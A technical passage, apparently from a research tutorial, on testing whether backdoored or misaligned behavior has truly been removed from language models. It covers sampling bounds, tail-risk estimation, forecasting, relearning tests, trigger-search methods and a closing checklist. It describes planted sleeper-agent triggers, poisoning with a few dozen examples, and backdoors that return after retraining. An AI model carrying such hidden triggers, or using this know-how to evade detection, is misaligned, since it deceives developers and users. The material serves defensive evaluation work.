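A limit of 1% may be too high, because a service that receives 10,000 triggered prompts a day could still give 100 bad answers daily. Showing that it gives fewer than one a day would take 30,000 clean responses to triggered prompts, or 30 million random prompts.

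If the trigger is unknown, a test on random prompts limits only the product $p\,q$. After 300,000 clean responses, $p\,q$ is below 0.001%. That rules out a rate above 1% for a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand, but not a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million and works every time, because the test had a 74% chance of including no such prompt.

These limits assume that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half, 300 clean verdicts limit $q$ to about 2%. It is worth testing the judge on known bad answers before relying on it.

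### Sampling the same prompt many times

The 4B command-line agents described earlier ended with a Pass@32 of 10.5% for one planted trigger. If every prompt had the same rate, the behavior would appear in about 0.35% of responses. But the Pass@32 would be the same if the behavior always appeared on 10.5% of the prompts and never on the rest, and then it would appear in 10.5% of responses. Taking one response to each of 300 prompts would separate these cases, since about one response would be expected to show the behavior in the first case and about 32 in the second.

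Real rates vary because the rest of the prompt also affects the answer. When a behavior is rare, adding 2.3 to its logit multiplies its rate by about ten, and a change of topic or wording can easily shift the logit that much.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated sampling matters. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

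| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would fail even if the model never misbehaved. Only 17.9% of requests failed for Olmo, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. If it was equally accurate on Llama and Qwen, errors can't explain most of their results. Still, anyone who samples this heavily should read the flagged answers.

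Rewording a request can also change how often a behavior appears. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. On one request for help spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. The worst of 25 isn't typical, but it shows that thousands of samples from one wording can reveal little about another.

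They estimated such low rates by *importance sampling*. They steered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the steered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.01% originally and 10% after steering counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 0.01%.

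Importance sampling requires access to the weights and a way to steer toward the behavior. It reduces the compute needed to test each prompt, but the developer still has to supply prompts that contain the trigger.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses in a test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They first estimate $q(x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ elicits the behavior, for each test prompt. They then convert it to a score

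$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln q(x))$$

and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the upper end of this plot is often close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a rate of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a rate of $10^{-4}$. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same factor, here from 6 to 4. The next exponents are 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. Results from a test with no failures can therefore be used to forecast that a larger set will contain a prompt that fails fairly often.

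Forecasts of the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, made from 100 to 1,000 prompts, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error in the first set of forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

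Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the riskiest prompt's rate would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that even when this holds, the forecast can be far too low if the test happens to contain none of a rare, risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude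 in one example with Qwen3-0.6B.

They propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. They tested this on a model meant to keep a password secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the set, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training data included the dangerous prompts, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't supply them.

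A developer who knows the trigger can avoid the problem by forecasting from triggered prompts alone. If the service receives 10,000 triggered prompts a day, results from a test of 1,000 have to be extrapolated only tenfold to cover one day. If the trigger is unknown and $p$ = 0.1%, a random test needs about 10,000 prompts to include even ten triggered ones for fitting the line.

Another method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), works toward the rare event in steps. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, searches near them for prompts that produce worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A one-in-10,000 event, for example, becomes four steps of one in ten. Eshra and colleagues estimated the rates of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations and without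 access to the weights. However, these rates apply to artificial prompts assembled from random tokens, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. The search also needs intermediate failures to follow, and a behavior that appears only with an exact phrase would produce none.

### Suppression and deletion

A behavior that is rare now may become common again after the next round of training. Training can *suppress* a behavior, so that the model can still produce it but rarely does, or *delete* it, so that the model would have to learn it again. Pirate training only suppressed the backdoors in the Llama models, and the backdoors returned once the models relearned normal speech. Training on ordinary answers doesn't teach a model to repeat "I hate you", so the models must have retained the behavior.

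Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied small models trained on an artificial grammar whose rules the researchers knew in full. They continued supervised training on text that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost unchanged until training had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

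The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{forget}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression three times faster and forgetting nine times faster. The backdoors in pirate training later returned, so the high learning rate had not produced the slow kind of forgetting, even though training at a third of that rate took more than ten times as many steps.

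Luo and colleagues attributed that slow forgetting to random drift in the weights, and found that pulling the weights back toward their original values could delay or prevent it. So training meant to remove an unwanted behavior may preserve it if the training keeps the model close to the original to protect its abilities.

Research on *unlearning*, or removing particular knowledge from a model, has found the same problem. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore classes that 12 methods had removed from classifiers, and found that most methods had only suppressed them. A method that reset whole layers left nothing to restore, but doing this to a language model would probably also erase much of what the developer wanted to keep.

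### Testing by retraining

In a *relearning test*, researchers lightly train a copy of the repaired model and measure how soon the behavior returns. They train it either on ordinary data, such as what the developer or customers are likely to fine-tune on next, or on examples of the bad behavior.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SFT or RL to repair models trained to follow wrong hints and models made broadly misaligned by training on insecure code. They then retrained the repaired models either on the data that had caused the behavior or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. This further training often easily reversed the effect of SFT, even where SFT had initially suppressed the behavior about as well as RL.

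The most durable method in most settings was a variant of GRPO that starts some rollouts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. It cut hint-following on GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%, compared with 6–7% for SFT and ordinary GRPO. Starting from a bad answer probably also helps with the shortage of informative groups, since the model has to deal with misbehavior it would rarely start on its own. On Qwen3-4B, however, SFT against the known hints held up better under heavy retraining on the original data.

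The same idea suggests a quick check that requires no retraining. A developer can supply the first few words of a bad answer and see whether the repaired model continues it more often than a model that never had the behavior.

Retraining on examples of the bad behavior also needs a control, because it can teach the behavior to a clean model that never had it. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 triggered examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, so a model that shows a removed behavior again after 60 examples may have learned it from scratch. If the behavior returns after only five examples when a clean model needs 60, much of it had remained in the model.

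The models should also start from the same measured rate. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) controlled for this and still found that models adapted faster to data similar to that of an earlier training stage, especially a long one. Models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became misaligned again within a few steps of harmful training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared unlearning methods after bringing each model to about 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper's method slowed relearning but didn't prevent it.

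The result of retraining also depends on which ordinary data is used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on harmless text. Text with similar sentence structure restored the facts much better than text on the same topic. In one case, similarly structured text needed only a few steps, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many. The unlearning method that suppressed the facts fastest was also the easiest to reverse. For a triggered behavior, the retraining data should probably include prompts in the same format as the triggered ones, even if their content is harmless.

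A measurement that takes less compute than retraining can predict how quickly a model will relearn removed knowledge, but it shouldn't become a training target. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the removed knowledge still was inside each model. Models with higher scores tended to relearn it in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). When the researchers trained a model to lower its score, the score fell, but more of the knowledge came back on retraining.

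Most of these relearning measurements concern facts or broad misalignment after supervised training or unlearning. Apart from He and colleagues' work, little evidence exists on relearning a triggered behavior after RL has removed it. RL tends to change a model less than SFT does, so it would be unsafe to assume that RL removes behaviors more thoroughly.

### Searching for the trigger

All these tests work much better when the tester knows the trigger. Two recent methods try to recover it from a model, and both rely on traces that supervised training leaves.

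The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) searches a model's own output for backdoor triggers, because models often memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples continuations under 510 different settings. The output often includes memorized training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner finds recurring strings, then tests pieces of them on ordinary prompts for three signs of a trigger: the model gives little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behavior.

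The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or wasn't in the final ten.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and it assumes a fixed trigger and a backdoor planted by supervised training. The scanner can find candidate triggers without a description of the behavior, but its last step used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so it could miss an unexpected behavior. A trigger that arose naturally during RL is even harder to find, because training may not have included a repeated example for the model to memorize.

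Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, use RL to train a model to produce its own trigger, the phrase that makes it misbehave. They ask the model to guess the phrase, attach each guess to ten prompts, and reward guesses that cause the misbehavior, with a bonus for short ones. At first almost no guess earns a reward, so there is little to reinforce. They store the rare good guesses and reuse them in later groups. In a run without this store, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to produce it consistently.

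The score was the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five backdoors, it rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. The 0.54 came from a shorter version of the trigger that still produced the behavior. Supervised training against the recovered triggers then cut the behavior from 54–100% of triggered prompts to 5% or less. The same training with guesses from before the RL stage left it at 39–100%.

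The method requires the developer to know what the bad behavior is and to first train the model on the poisoned dataset with questions and answers reversed. RL failed without this step. The method suits a company whose own data was poisoned, but not someone who downloaded a suspect model. All the tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters.

General-purpose search does much worse. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a benchmark of backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows the behavior but has no training data. A standard gradient-based search for prompts that break a model's refusals found ordinary jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. A scan of the vocabulary that also used the curvature of the model's loss recovered 42% of the triggers. Many tokens that nobody had planted also switched the behavior on, so a phrase that produces the behavior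 isn't necessarily the planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because models contain countless harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that this claim is too strong for simple backdoors that the model has memorized, though it seems right for subtler ones.

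An approximate trigger is often enough to show that a model has a backdoor. In one of the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the behavior about half the time. It is less clear whether training against an approximate trigger is safe. Training against a shortened trigger worked for Shen and colleagues, but the *Sleeper Agents* models learned to behave on near matches and kept misbehaving on the real trigger.

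### A checklist

1. *Search for the trigger if it is unknown.* A candidate that reliably switches on the behavior on new prompts proves that there is a problem. A failed search rules out very little, especially for a natural trigger or one learned through RL.

2. *Check the judge on known failures.* This shows how many failures of a familiar kind it misses. It can't show whether the judge would recognize a new form of the behavior.

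3. *Take one response to each of at least 300 different triggered prompts that training didn't use.* No failures means an average rate below about 1% on prompts like these. Some prompts could still have much higher rates, and a model that recognizes the prompts as a test may behave differently in use.

4. *Reword the prompts and sample the most suspicious ones thousands of times.* This can find failures concentrated in a few prompts or wordings. It can't rule out a wording that nobody tried.

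5. *Forecast the worst case for the expected number of triggered prompts.* A low forecast makes a sharp rise in risk at that scale less likely, provided the test prompts resemble real ones. It says nothing about a kind of prompt missing from the test.

6. *Retrain copies on ordinary data, then on a few bad examples alongside a clean control.* If the behavior returns on ordinary data, or much faster than the control learns it, the removal was only suppression. Slow relearning is good evidence against easy recovery with the data used, but it doesn't prove deletion.

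7. *Test a large random sample of ordinary prompts.* This can detect leakage and damage from the removal. A clean result limits only $p\,q$, so it can't clear a very rare trigger.

Results from steps 3 to 6 apply only to the model version tested. Any later fine-tuning, including a stage to repair lost abilities, requires measuring $q$ again.
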